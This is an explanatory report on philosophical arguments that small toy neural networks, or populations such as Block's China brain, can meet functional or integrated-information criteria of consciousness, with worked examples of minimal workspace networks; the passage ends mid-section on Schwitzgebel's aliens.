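# The small-network and multiple-realisation arguments against functional criteria of consciousness

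## What the two arguments claim

The small-network and multiple-realisation arguments are objections to theories on which an abstract feature of a system, such as feedback between its parts or the sharing of information across it, is enough to make the system conscious. In the small-network argument, critics look for the smallest system with that feature, which is often a handful of neurons. In the multiple-realisation argument, they look for the strangest, such as a crowd of people passing messages by radio in the same pattern as signals between brain cells. Most people would hesitate to call the neurons or the crowd conscious, and if neither is, the feature is not enough for consciousness.

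Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner named the small-network argument in *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007). One of their examples was a pair of neurons wired to each other. The idea of multiple realisation is forty years older, and philosophers first used it to defend functional theories, which it now threatens.

### Consciousness, function and realisation

In this report, a system is conscious if it has experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. The phrase "what it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel's essay about bats, and *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) compares the bat with the bee. Most of us readily accept that there is something it is like to be a bat, though we struggle to imagine what. People disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be a bee, which has about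 a million neurons in a very different arrangement from ours. The small-network and multiple-realisation arguments concern the same question about systems much less like us than bees are.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, whatever the system is made of. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, the wish to be rid of it, and crying out. For a functionalist, any internal state with those causes and effects is pain. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) point out in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the reference to other internal states separates functionalism from behaviourism, the view that the mind is only a set of dispositions to behave. On the functionalist view, two systems could give the same answer to every question and still differ mentally if they reach their answers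 through different internal steps.

The pattern of causal roles in a system, described without naming its material, is its functional organisation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this exact. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, describes an organism by a table. For every combination of a current state and a set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and of each motor output:

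P(next state | state, input) and P(output | state, input).

The table gives no other information about the states, so anything that has distinct states related by those probabilities is a realisation of the organisation. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push when it is unlocked lets one person through and locks it again. Steel ratchets, electrical relays or an attendant with a rope can all realise the turnstile's table. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when physically different systems share one functional organisation.

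A feature is sufficient for consciousness if everything that has it is conscious, and necessary if everything conscious has it. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) gives the corresponding tests: a proposed mechanism is not sufficient if it is present without consciousness, and not necessary if consciousness is present without it. From here on, "criterion" means a feature that is sufficient for consciousness according to a theory.

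### Four theories and their criteria

Recurrent processing theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, divides seeing into two stages. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) describes the first as an unconscious sweep of signals from early visual areas to later ones, and the second as feedback from the later areas to the earlier ones, which makes the perception conscious.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a model of the brain. On this theory, the contents of many specialised processors compete for entry to a shared workspace. The winning content becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it back to the processors and to systems for speech, planning and decision.

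Higher-order theory developed from the work of the philosopher David Rosenthal. According to the theory, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Someone whose brain registers a briefly flashed word, but who forms no representation of seeing it, would therefore have seen it unconsciously.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory (IIT). Its proponents start from properties they take every experience to have, such as unity, and derive from them what a physical system must be like to have experience. A system's integrated information, written Φ, is the degree to which its causal power cannot be reduced to that of its parts. According to IIT, consciousness is identical to the cause-effect structure of a system whose Φ is a local maximum.

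Some of these theories are not functionalist in the ordinary sense. Doerig and colleagues class recurrent processing theory and IIT as causal structure theories, because they tie consciousness to how a system's parts act on each other, not only to what the system does. But as Usher and colleagues observe, both theories allow a non-biological system to be conscious if it has the right network structure. That is enough for the critic's argument, because when a criterion leaves material or size open, the critic can look for a system that meets it but seems too small, or made of the wrong material, to be conscious.

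### How multiple realisation changed sides

In 1967, Putnam argued against identity theorists, who held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as water is H₂O. If pain is some physical-chemical state B, then every creature in pain must be in B, including mammals, reptiles and molluscs. Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain. Octopus and mammal brains evolved separately, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they shared B. Putnam thought this was possible, since octopus and mammal eyes had converged on nearly the same structure, but he called the hypothesis ambitious. The identity theorist needs the same coincidence for hunger and every other mental state, and the theory is false if even one state that the two animals share has a different physical basis in each. A functional account doesn't need this coincidence, because a functional state can be the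 same in both animals even though their tissue differs.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point from pain to whole sciences. Economists have laws about monetary exchange, and every exchange is a physical event, but one may involve strings of wampum, another dollar bills and another signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be an endless list of alternatives joined by "or", and it would not appear in any law of physics. Fodor expected psychological kinds to relate to neurological kinds in the same way, though he granted that this was an empirical conjecture. He also repeated, with approval, Putnam's remark that equivalent automata "can be made out of practically anything".

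Ned Block, a critic of functionalism, imagined the population of China connected by telephone, with each person doing the work of one neuron, and doubted that the whole system would taste ice cream. Like the octopus example, his case relies on the idea that different materials can realise the same organisation, but it challenges functionalism instead of identity theory. The claim that pain is state B implies both that whatever is in pain is in B and that whatever is in B is in pain. The octopus challenges the first implication for identity theorists, who take B to be a brain state, because it seems to feel pain without being in that state. Block's population challenges the second for functionalists, who take B to be a functional state, because it seems to have the right organisation without experience. Functionalists made their description abstract enough to include the octopus, and as a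 result it also includes Block's population. Herzog and colleagues raise a similar objection using networks that are unusually small rather than made of unusual material.

The evidence differs, though. Octopuses exist, but nobody has organised a billion people into a brain, so the critic has to argue from what would be true if somebody did. A theorist whose criterion is supposed to hold for every possible system cannot object to that, but one who claims only that it is a law of nature can fairly ask whether the imagined system is physically possible. This objection doesn't apply to small networks, since anyone can build one.

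Multiple realisation has other uses that are easy to confuse with Block's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam himself later used it against functionalism, arguing that one mental state can occur in systems that are in different computational states. This is the octopus argument with computational states in place of physical ones. Doerig and colleagues argue that because a function can have many realisations, a theory of consciousness has to provide some way to tell which systems are conscious.

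### Three claims that cannot all be true

Both arguments have one logical form. Let F be a theory's criterion and S a system that the critic has built or imagined. Then consider:

1. Every system that has F is conscious.
2. S has F.
3. S is not conscious.

Any two of these rule out the third. If F is recurrent processing and S is two neurons that excite each other, the result is a small-network argument. If F is the functional organisation of a human brain and S is Block's population, the result is a multiple-realisation argument.

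These arguments do not refute a theorist who claims only that F is necessary for consciousness, because that claim allows for an unconscious S that has F. Stephen Grossberg, for example, proposed that all conscious states are resonant states, meaning roughly that signals passing back and forth between layers of neurons settle into a stable pattern. A network of seven neurons can resonate, but this does not refute Grossberg because, as Herzog and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, he stated that he was not claiming that all resonant states are conscious. *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* (2024) defends IIT in a similar way, by treating it as a source of necessary conditions only. This would be a retreat for IIT's own proponents, who claim an identity.

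Theorists can avoid the problem of S by claiming only that a feature is necessary for consciousness, but this tells us little, since a supply of oxygen is necessary for human consciousness too. Herzog and colleagues suspect that many of the features in the literature are "trivially necessary rather than sufficient", meaning that each belongs to some larger set of conditions that would suffice together, and the theory has not named the others. A necessity claim is also open to the multiple-realisation argument. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (2016) gives this as a reason for not calling any particular group of neurons necessary for an experience, because doing so would rule out conscious machines, and silicon replacements for damaged brain tissue, before anyone had investigated them. Theorists therefore have good reason to claim sufficiency, but then they have to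 deal with S.

### Four exits

The first reply is to deny that S has F. Perhaps two neurons around a tiny hub are not a global workspace, since "global" implies a wide range of receiving systems. This may well be right, but the theorist must then say how wide the range has to be, and Birch finds no principled answer in the theory as it stands. The reply works better where the criterion is precise. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) compares a small attractor network, whose activity settles into stored patterns, with a lookup table that returns the same outputs for the same inputs. The network corrects itself if it is disturbed midway, whereas the table lacks this organisation because it has no corresponding intermediate states to disturb.

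A theorist can instead accept that S is conscious. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that any principled theory must imply some simplest conscious system, so discomfort about simplicity is no objection by itself. She is a proponent of IIT, whose defenders accept that two neurons with mutual connections can be conscious. But if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a brain with more than ten billion neurons may contain a vast number of conscious parts, and the theorist has to explain why each of us seems to be only one subject. This is the large-network argument. IIT's defenders can reply that only local maxima of Φ are conscious, but this reply isn't available to a theorist who appeals only to recurrence or broadcasting.

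Defenders of functional criteria have added conditions to F since the debate began. Putnam required that no organism capable of pain be divisible into parts that each have the right organisation, and he said that the purpose was to exclude swarms of bees. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* does the same to exclude the attractor network that it had used against the lookup table. It says the network meets the formal criteria in a minimal sense but is not a plausible candidate for consciousness, because it lacks self-modelling, global availability and continuity over time. Albantakis calls such additions unscientific when their only purpose is to avoid an uncomfortable result and they explain nothing further. That seems fair, and it leaves room for additions that do explain something. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020) avoids the charge of adding conditions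 after the fact, because it proposes eight from the outset as jointly sufficient, including selective attention, an evaluative system and a distinction between self and other. If a theory adds a condition G, its criterion becomes "F and G", and the critic can look for the smallest system that has both. If "F and G" is merely sufficient, the theory no longer implies that S is conscious, but it doesn't imply that S is unconscious unless G is also necessary.

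The last response is to limit the claim to certain creatures. Identity theorists did this first. The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam's octopus example by comparing it to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other until one adds "this week" and "last week". In the same way, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Birch describes a similar "cautious" reading of global workspace theory, on which entry to the workspace makes a content conscious in healthy adult humans and nothing follows about anything else. Usher and colleagues recommend the restriction as a research policy, with theories tested on humans and not on systems very different from us. This response is the safest but the least informative, because a theory so limited cannot be applied to octopuses, infants or machines. Doerig and colleagues make this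 complaint, which they call the other-systems argument.

To test a criterion, one states F precisely enough to build a system that has it, builds or describes the smallest and strangest systems that seem to have F, and checks that they do. One then judges whether those systems are conscious, and only after that chooses a way out of the argument. Definitions, mathematics and engineering can settle much about whether S has F. Whether S is conscious is harder to settle, because researchers calibrate their measures of consciousness on people who can report what they experience, which a network of seven neurons cannot do.

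## Building the smallest system that meets a criterion

To build the smallest system with some feature, a critic takes the theorist's description of the feature and leaves out whatever it doesn't mention. If the description mentions feedback but not eyes, memory or a body, the network can lack all three. The result is a toy model. Albantakis places toy models between detailed simulations, which can be too complicated to understand, and thought experiments, which usually have no working parts. Because a toy model has working parts, anyone can check whether it does what its builder claims. Herzog and colleagues described five in 2007, most of them in a sentence or two, and some are more convincing than others.

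### Loops, synchrony and resonance

Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent system. If each fires one step after the other has fired, setting off the first neuron once keeps activity passing back and forth between them forever. Herzog and colleagues used this pair to argue against Lamme's recurrent processing theory. A single neuron with a synapse onto itself would be smaller, but Lamme's feedback runs between two stages of processing, which requires at least two neurons.

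Whether the pair of neurons meets Lamme's criterion depends on how one words the theory. According to Doerig and colleagues, Lamme doubted that people's reports are always an adequate measure of consciousness, and proposed measuring it by the presence of recurrent processing. The pair meets that criterion. But Lamme chose recurrence because the visual system needs it to organise an image, for instance by grouping the parts that belong together, and two neurons have no image to organise. A defender of the theory could add grouping to the criterion, and the critic would then need a larger network, though perhaps not a very large one.

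Other researchers tied consciousness to neurons that oscillate or fire in time with each other. Herzog and colleagues proposed three interconnected neurons firing in synchrony as a system that meets this criterion. If each neuron fires at the next step only when fewer than two of the three are firing now, then after one step all three are in the same state, whatever state they started in. From then on they alternate between all firing and all being silent. According to the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, whose theory was one of the targets, different regions of the cortex represent different contents, and they bind those contents into one percept by firing in time with each other. The three neurons have no different contents to bind, because they are always in the same state as each other.

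A footnote in the 2007 paper gives a more damaging example than the synchrony one. Three neurons, each described by a single nonlinear differential equation, can settle to a fixed point, oscillate or behave chaotically. Three neurons can therefore meet any criterion that requires only that activity be of one of these kinds in the long run.

The seven-neuron network is the best of the five. It comes from Grossberg's theory of resonance, in which a remembered pattern is compared with an incoming one. Three input neurons register the incoming pattern, and three competing neurons each store a template. The seventh sets the vigilance, or how closely a template must match. Suppose the input is 110 and the templates are 110, 100 and 001. The first template overlaps most with the input, so its neuron wins and suppresses the other two. It then sends its template back to the input neurons. Because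 the template matches the input, the signals in the two directions reinforce each other. If the input had been 111, the best template would have covered only two of the three active inputs, and with strict vigilance the network would have rejected the match.

Herzog and colleagues point out that a network of this size is enough for resonance, learning and working memory. It therefore does much of what Grossberg wanted resonance to do. Doerig and colleagues estimate that even a hierarchy of such computations needs fewer than a hundred neurons.

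Small networks can also reproduce experimental results. In binocular rivalry, a person looks at a different image with each eye, say a cat and a house, and sees first one and then the other. Doerig and colleagues present a six-neuron network that explains the alternation, and they call it a model of rivalry, not of consciousness. A theorist therefore can't answer the small-network argument just by showing that a model fits the data from one such experiment.

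The thermostat is the weakest case. Herzog and colleagues used it against theories that explain perception as a closed loop of sensing and acting. One neuron fires when the room is cold and excites a second, which switches on the heater. No connection runs back from the second neuron to the first, so the network itself is feedforward and would not meet Lamme's criterion. The loop closes through the room, which warms up until the first neuron stops firing.

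Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, whose theory was the target, hold that the quality of a sensation lies in a law relating what a person does to what they sense. A sponge feels soft because it squashes when pressed, and feeling the softness means being mentally ready to confirm that it will squash. A thermostat is part of a loop that follows a law, but it cannot test that law. In 2020 Doerig and colleagues, including Herzog, made a reasonable retreat from the 2007 paper. They judged the loops in this theory too complex for the small-network argument, but added that a thermostat would count as conscious if the loops were defined as simple information processing.

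### Nine neurons and a measure of complexity

Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998 that consciousness needs a functional cluster with a rich repertoire of internal states. A functional cluster is a group of neurons that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the brain. The proposal drew on *A measure for brain complexity* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1994), which defined a quantity called neural complexity. This quantity combines the relative independence of small groups of units with the dependence that appears in large groups.

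Herzog and colleagues met both requirements with nine neurons in three clusters of three. The first requirement is easy to meet, because the clustering index compares how strongly the neurons in a group depend on each other with how strongly the group depends on neurons outside it. Weakening the connections between clusters can therefore raise the index as high as one likes.

For the rich repertoire, they let each neuron have 2^p possible states, which one can write as strings of p bits. The three neurons in a cluster start with different strings and agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. They take 100 milliseconds over the first bit, 50 over the second, and half as long again over each bit after that. With p = 3, the strings might be 101, 100 and 011. The first bits are 1, 1 and 0, so all three neurons adopt 1. The second bits give 0 and the third give 1. After 100 + 50 + 25 = 175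 milliseconds, all three neurons are in state 101. In general the time is

100 + 50 + … + 200/2^p = 200 × (1 − 1/2^p) milliseconds,

which stays below 200 however large p is. The network can therefore reach any level of complexity within the few hundred milliseconds that conscious perception seems to take.

The number of neurons stays at nine, but each neuron needs 2^p states that have different effects on the others. That is 8 states for p = 3, 1,024 for p = 10 and more than a million for p = 20. For three units, Tononi and colleagues' measure is the average mutual information between one unit and the other two, which is the number of bits one learns about a unit from the other two. After the vote, this is p bits if every outcome is equally likely. If each neuron could only fire or stay silent, it could never exceed one bit, so higher values require more states per neuron.

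Suppose we replace each neuron with p simpler ones, one for each bit, that can only fire or stay silent. A cluster then has 3p neurons. The vote on each bit ignores the other bits, so these neurons form p separate groups of three, with no connections between groups. The single cluster with a rich repertoire is therefore p small clusters, each of which ends up either all firing or all silent.

Real neurons have more than two states, and Herzog and colleagues suggest that different firing rates or temporal patterns could serve as these states. But with p = 8 the last vote must finish in about 0.8 milliseconds, less than a single spike usually lasts, which leaves little time for a rate or pattern. The construction does reveal a gap in the measure, since its definition doesn't limit how much one unit can do, but it doesn't show that nine ordinary neurons can be as complex as a brain.

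### A two-stage program

Higher-order theories appear in the 2007 paper only in a list of other approaches to which its authors thought similar considerations apply. Doerig and colleagues later supplied an example. If a higher-order representation is just the second stage of a two-stage computation, then any two-stage computer program is conscious. Here is one:

x = 1 if a light sensor reads above 5, otherwise x = 0

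y = 1 if x = 1, otherwise y = 0

If y = 1 represents the program as being in the state x = 1, then according to higher-order theory the program consciously perceives light.

It is doubtful that y represents x. It equals 1 exactly when the sensor reads above 5, so it could just as well represent the light. It also cannot be wrong about x, whereas people can be wrong about what they have seen. A better second stage would set y = 1 only when the reading is more than 2 away from 5. Then y would indicate whether x is likely to be right, which is a crude form of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. Some higher-order theorists connect higher-order representations with metacognitive areas of the prefrontal cortex. But the improved program is no longer than the first, so it is very little help to a theorist who was embarrassed by the first.

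Doerig and colleagues also consider the opposite reading, on which a higher-order thought is a thought in the everyday human sense. The program clearly has no such thoughts, but the theorist must then explain what a thought is and which nonhuman creatures have them. The same choice arises for theories based on prediction or on the brain's model of its own attention. A theory faces the small-network argument if its mechanism is simple and precise, and the other-systems argument if its mechanism is vague. Doerig and colleagues suggest that these theories may be unable to avoid both. Their evidence is how theorists have stated their mechanisms so far, which doesn't prove that no mechanism could be both precise and demanding.

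### A five-neuron workspace, unit by unit

For global workspace theory, Doerig and colleagues propose two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, without saying what the workspace contains. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, are more specific. They argue that, if the theory is true, a system is conscious just in case it meets four conditions:

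1. It has modules that process information in parallel.
2. Representations from the modules compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace. The activity of the modules and the current state of the workspace both influence which ones get in.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates the representations, in part to make them coherent with each other and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many modules.

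They arrived at these conditions partly by asking what a workspace is useful for, and partly by imagining changes to a conscious system. Someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would presumably stay conscious, so the conditions do not require the workspace to be small. A conscious system would presumably also stay conscious if it gained a module that sent information to the workspace and received none back, so the conditions do not require broadcast to every module. This seems a sensible way to separate what is essential from what is peculiar to humans, but each requirement they drop makes it easier for a small network to qualify.

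Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then describe the small network as an objection to their own view. Two sensory neurons, which respond to different inputs, feed a workspace of two neurons. One workspace neuron handles ignition, which controls entry, and the other handles processing. The processing neuron sends signals to an action neuron that moves a robotic limb, and back to both sensory neurons. They say only that such a system "might come close" to satisfying the conditions, and that adding a few more neurons might be enough.

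They give no rules for the neurons, so the following ones are only an illustration. L and R are sensors for a left and a right light, I is ignition, P is processing and M is movement. Each unit is 1 when it fires and 0 when it is silent, and l and r are 1 when the left and right lights are on. At each step:

- L fires if 4l + 3L + P − 3R ≥ 4
- R fires if 4r + 3R + P − 4L ≥ 4
- I fires if L + R ≥ 1
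- P fires if I = 1
- M fires if P = 1

The letters in each condition stand for values one step earlier. Every unit adds its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, so none has hidden extra states, unlike the units in the nine-neuron network. A light is enough to make its sensor fire. After the light goes off, the sensor keeps firing only with input from P, since 3 + 1 = 4. The two sensors inhibit each other, and L wins ties because inhibition affects it slightly less.

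Suppose the lights come on at step 0 and go off at step 3, with every unit silent at the start. The table lists the units that fire.

| Step | Left light only | Right light only | Both lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | R | L, R |
| 2 | L, I | R, I | L, I |
| 3 | L, I, P | R, I, P | L, I, P |
| 4 | L, I, P, M | R, I, P, M | L, I, P, M |

The network meets the first condition if a single neuron can be a module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe modules as relatively autonomous and as processing task-specific information, and L and R fit that description minimally.

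The system does better on the second condition. When both lights come on, L shuts R out by step 2, so the sensors do compete. The state of the workspace also affects which sensor wins. Suppose R is firing, the right light has gone off and the left light comes on. If P is firing, it keeps R firing, and R keeps L silent. If P is silent, R stops and L takes over a step later.

The network fails the third condition. P keeps firing after the lights have gone off, so it maintains something. But the columns of the table differ only in L and R. The ignition, processing and movement units go through the same states whichever light was on, so the workspace holds no record of which input won. That record exists only in the sensors, which are outside the workspace. P also doesn't manipulate anything, because it only copies I.

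The fourth condition fails for the same reason. P broadcasts a signal to every other module, but the signal indicates only that something won, so the limb moves the same way for either light.

A single processing neuron that is either firing or silent has only two states, but the workspace has to distinguish three situations, in which the left input won, the right input won, or neither did. No choice of rules can fix this. If firing meant left and silence meant right, a win for the right would look the same as an empty workspace. Steady firing could instead mean left and firing on every other step could mean right, but the receiving units would then need extra neurons to remember the previous step.

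Replacing P with two neurons solves the problem. One fires when L and I have both just fired, and the other when R and I have both just fired. Each now signals which input arrived, excites its own sensor and weakly inhibits the other sensor. The ignition neuron also becomes useful, because it delays entry by one step. The competition is over by then, so two inputs that arrive together do not both get in. The limb needs a second movement neuron to respond differently to the two lights, which brings the total to seven.

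Nothing in this network turns the winner off. An eighth neuron can fix this by firing after either movement neuron and silencing the sensors, the ignition neuron and the processing neurons, which leaves the network ready for a new input. With eight neurons, the network has competition, a record of the winner, a broadcast of that record and a way to start again, but it still does not manipulate representations in any serious sense. To compare the latest winner with the previous one, for example, the workspace would need some memory and perhaps half a dozen more units.

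Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were therefore right that five neurons are not quite enough, and probably right that a few more would be. The workspace can also stay small when the range of contents is richer. To record which of n inputs won, or that none did, it needs log₂(n + 1) on-off neurons, rounded up, which is 2 for two inputs, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. The modules that produce and use a million different contents would have to be much bigger, so a theorist who wants to exclude small systems would do better to set requirements for the modules than for the workspace.

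### Meeting the label without the content

Several of these constructions fail in the same way. The theorist's term applies to something in the network, but the network cannot do what the theorist needed the term to describe. The three neurons fire in synchrony but bind nothing, and the five-neuron workspace broadcasts a signal without passing on the content that won the competition. In such cases the critic has not yet shown that S has F.

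One way to test a small network is to check whether it does the job the theorist gave the feature. The seven-neuron resonance network does this fairly well, and so does the eight-neuron workspace, except in manipulating representations. If a network fails the test, the critic can usually add the missing ability and recount the neurons. Such additions raised the workspace from five neurons to eight, and it is hard to see how they would raise it to the billions in a brain.

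Theorists are partly to blame when they name a property without defining it for the critic. Albantakis observes that global workspace theory has no formal test for whether an arbitrary system has a workspace, or for what counts as broadcasting. Dehaene and his colleagues simulated a simple neural workspace in 1998 and said that it was not an exhaustive description of a conscious one, but a critic cannot tell from this what a complete description would include.

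Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a more sympathetic explanation of why small networks are so easy to find. Scientists prefer simple theories, and a simple system can play a simple functional role. A functional theory that avoided the problem would be less simple, and in that respect less attractive.

### What the 2007 paper concluded

Herzog and colleagues still regard features such as recurrence and complexity as necessary for consciousness, though not sufficient. They argue that neurons need recurrent loops to keep a stimulus available, because conscious perception seems to arise only some hundreds of milliseconds after the stimulus and a neuron's membrane holds a signal for a much shorter time. This is a good reason to expect recurrence in brains, but a machine whose parts held a signal for half a second would not need the loops. The argument therefore doesn't show that recurrence is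 necessary for consciousness in general.

They ask the theorist which kind of connectivity, or what exact degree of complexity on which mathematical measure, is sufficient for consciousness, and why. They also reject the idea that consciousness is beyond the reach of science, and say that their argument should not hinder work on models of it.

They claim that a minimal network exists for each model of consciousness, but they built networks for only a handful and extended the claim to the rest by analogy. The analogy gives a reason to expect more such networks but doesn't prove that every possible criterion has one. They are also inconsistent on the main point, which is whether the small network is conscious. Early in the paper it "does not exhibit consciousness", while in the summary it is one "to which one would not like to assign consciousness". The paper supports only the second claim,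 since none of the constructions tests whether a network has experience.

They propose the small-network argument as a benchmark that every model of consciousness should meet, and compare it with the standard data sets that helped organise research in machine learning. The comparison is partly useful, because a theorist who has to say what a model implies about two, seven or nine neurons must state the model more exactly. But a typical machine-learning data set includes correct answers for scoring a program, whereas the expected answer here, that the network is not conscious, is the judgement of the people who set the test.

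## Realising the same organisation in people or other large systems

A theorist can answer the small-network argument by adding conditions to the criterion, since eight neurons do very little of what a human brain does. That answer fails against a system that copies a person's whole functional organisation in a different material, because the copy meets every functional condition the person meets. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, described two such copies, both run by people.

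### Block's two designs

Block begins with a table, like the one for the turnstile, that describes a machine selling Coke for ten cents and taking nickels and dimes. The machine has two states, depending on whether it already holds a nickel, so its table has four squares, one for each pairing of a state with a coin. Four people could do the machine's work if each learned one square and they kept a card on the wall showing the current state.

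On the simplest version of functionalism, a person also has a table, though a far larger one, and each mental state is a state in that table. Block imagines a body that looks human from the outside. Inside its head, nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that move the muscles. Little men watch the lights and a card that shows the current state. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. He seldom has to do this, and it takes little intelligence. But together the men realise the same table as the person they copy.

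In the second design, the population of China, which Block put at a billion, replaces the little men. Everyone has a two-way radio linked to other people and to the artificial body, and satellites display the state card to the whole country. They do this for an hour, which is long enough because a system's functional organisation depends on what it would do in other states and with other inputs, not only on what it actually does. For example, a calculator that is only ever used to add 2 and 2 could still have multiplied them.

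People often retell Block's story with one person for each neuron, as Usher and colleagues do, with telephones. In Block's version, each person does the work of one square of the table, and nobody corresponds to any part of the brain. The difference matters to the argument because Block was less sure about the popular version. In a footnote, he considers a billion little men who each simulate one neuron, and he concedes that intuition "seems to founder" there.

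### A doubt and what it supports

Block claims only that there is "prima facie doubt" about whether these systems have mental states, and especially whether they have qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the hurt of a pain. If the body feels nothing when the little men put it into the state that functionalists identify with pain, pain is not that state. Anyone who doubts that the body has experience therefore has at least as much reason to doubt that pain is that state. Block calls this the absent qualia argument. The argument gives no new reason to doubt that the body has experience.

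Block knows that intuitions are weak evidence, since people once found it absurd that the earth moves. He therefore argues that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. This puts the burden of proof on functionalists, who can meet it by supplying any one of the three, as most replies to Block try to do.

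If the little men copied the actual steps of human information processing, with one producing items from a list and another comparing them, every true psychological theory about us would also be true of the body. Block accepts this as a reason to credit the body with beliefs and memories. In this case he doubts only that it would have experience, because he suspects that psychology doesn't explain experience. An information-processing criterion is therefore open to his objection even if it comes from good science.

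In one of Block's examples, a rich enough sheik arranges the economy of Bolivia to match his own functional organisation. The economy could match it if a theory describes inputs and outputs without saying what kind they are. One of its states might be a value of the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block treats it as certain that the economy would have no mental states, so the theory would wrongly attribute them to it. If the theory instead requires inputs and outputs to be nerve signals, it wrongly excludes machines and aliens without nerves. Block doubts that any description avoids both faults. How serious the first fault is depends on what realisation requires, and some philosophers have worried that even rocks and walls realise programs.

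### Bodies built of tiny creatures

A functionalist might try to exclude Block's little men with Putnam's ban on organisms whose parts have the right organisation. Block thinks the ban needs rewording first. A ban only on organisms that divide entirely into such parts would allow the little men's body, which also has ordinary mechanical parts, while a ban on any organism with a sentient part would exclude pregnant women. The best version he can find excludes organisms with parts that have the organisation of a sentient being and also play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

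Block then describes a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the people are much smaller than our elementary particles. They build ships the size of electrons and protons and fly them exactly as electrons and protons move, so that large fleets behave like carbon and oxygen. You settle there without knowing this, grow food and breathe the air. After a few years your body consists mostly of ships. Your synapses work as they did before, and Block sees no reason to think you would feel less pain. But the crews have the organisation of sentient beings, and everything in your body depends on them, so the repaired ban would imply that you feel nothing.

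Block also uses the real example of patients whose surgeons have cut the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain. Each half then seems to have the organisation of a sentient being, and people who lose one half remain sentient. If each half of an ordinary brain has such an organisation, the ban on parts organised like sentient beings would prevent nearly all of us from counting as sentient.

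The ships example also means that Block can no longer call a system unconscious just because it is built of people. He says the two cases differ because the ships change only your microphysics and leave your psychology and neurophysiology alone, whereas the body run by little men need not share either with us. That seems to explain why the two cases strike us differently. It also explains why he wavered over the case with one man per neuron, where the psychology is ours but the neurophysiology is not.

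*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) raises a similar difficulty for IIT's rule about local maxima, which allows only one of two nested systems to be conscious. Under this rule, if a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, integrated more information than a human brain, all the voters would lose consciousness. A single postal vote could cause this without changing anyone's behaviour.

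### Speed, numbers and point of view

People with radios are far slower than neurons, so the Chinese system could not hold a conversation or play bridge with us. Block doesn't see why this matters. We might meet intelligent beings who looked almost motionless until we watched them on time-lapse film, and they might need slow-motion film to make sense of us. He adds that a version running at normal speed is possible in principle. That possibility doesn't answer a theorist who claims only that a law of nature links functional organisation to consciousness.

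The objection from numbers is harder for Block to answer. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that representing a human mind would take at least 10^30,000,000 little men. Nobody can picture that many, so our intuitions about a billion people would be irrelevant. Sayan, in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, replies that the Churchlands wrongly assigned a man to every possible combination of input and state.

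If each person handles only one square, a billion people are far too few. They could cover a thousand states and a million inputs, but twenty nerve fibres, each either on or off, already give about a million inputs. However, one person could follow a rule that covers many squares. Or one person could stand in for each neuron, which would take about a hundred billion people. That is more people than are alive, but far fewer than the Churchlands' number. Block was also less sure about this design.

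Another reply is that we picture the parts rather than the whole system. We find no experience when we imagine people with radios, but we would find none by looking at neurons either. Schwitzgebel recalls Leibniz, who imagined walking into an enlarged brain as into a mill, and suggests that looking closely at the machinery keeps us from seeing the whole. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, similarly finds it just as counterintuitive that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, even though they do.

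Block anticipated this objection and agrees that a lump of grey tissue looks no more suited to having experience than a group of little men. He replies that we know we have brains and experience, so we have an overwhelming reason to ignore the doubt about brains and no such reason in the case of the little men. That is fair, but if the intuition is wrong in the one case we can check, it deserves little weight in the others. His second point is better. Somebody designed the body to imitate us, which explains why it screams without assuming that it feels pain. Its behaviour is therefore not good evidence of experience, but it is not evidence against experience either, and the point does not apply to a system that nobody designed to imitate us.

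### A country as a candidate

Schwitzgebel imagines two species that evolved on different planets. Supersquids have brains spread over a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while exchanging signals by light. Antheads look like woolly mammoths and have ten million insects in their heads instead of neurons. Both species talk and make art, and they are about as intelligent as we are.

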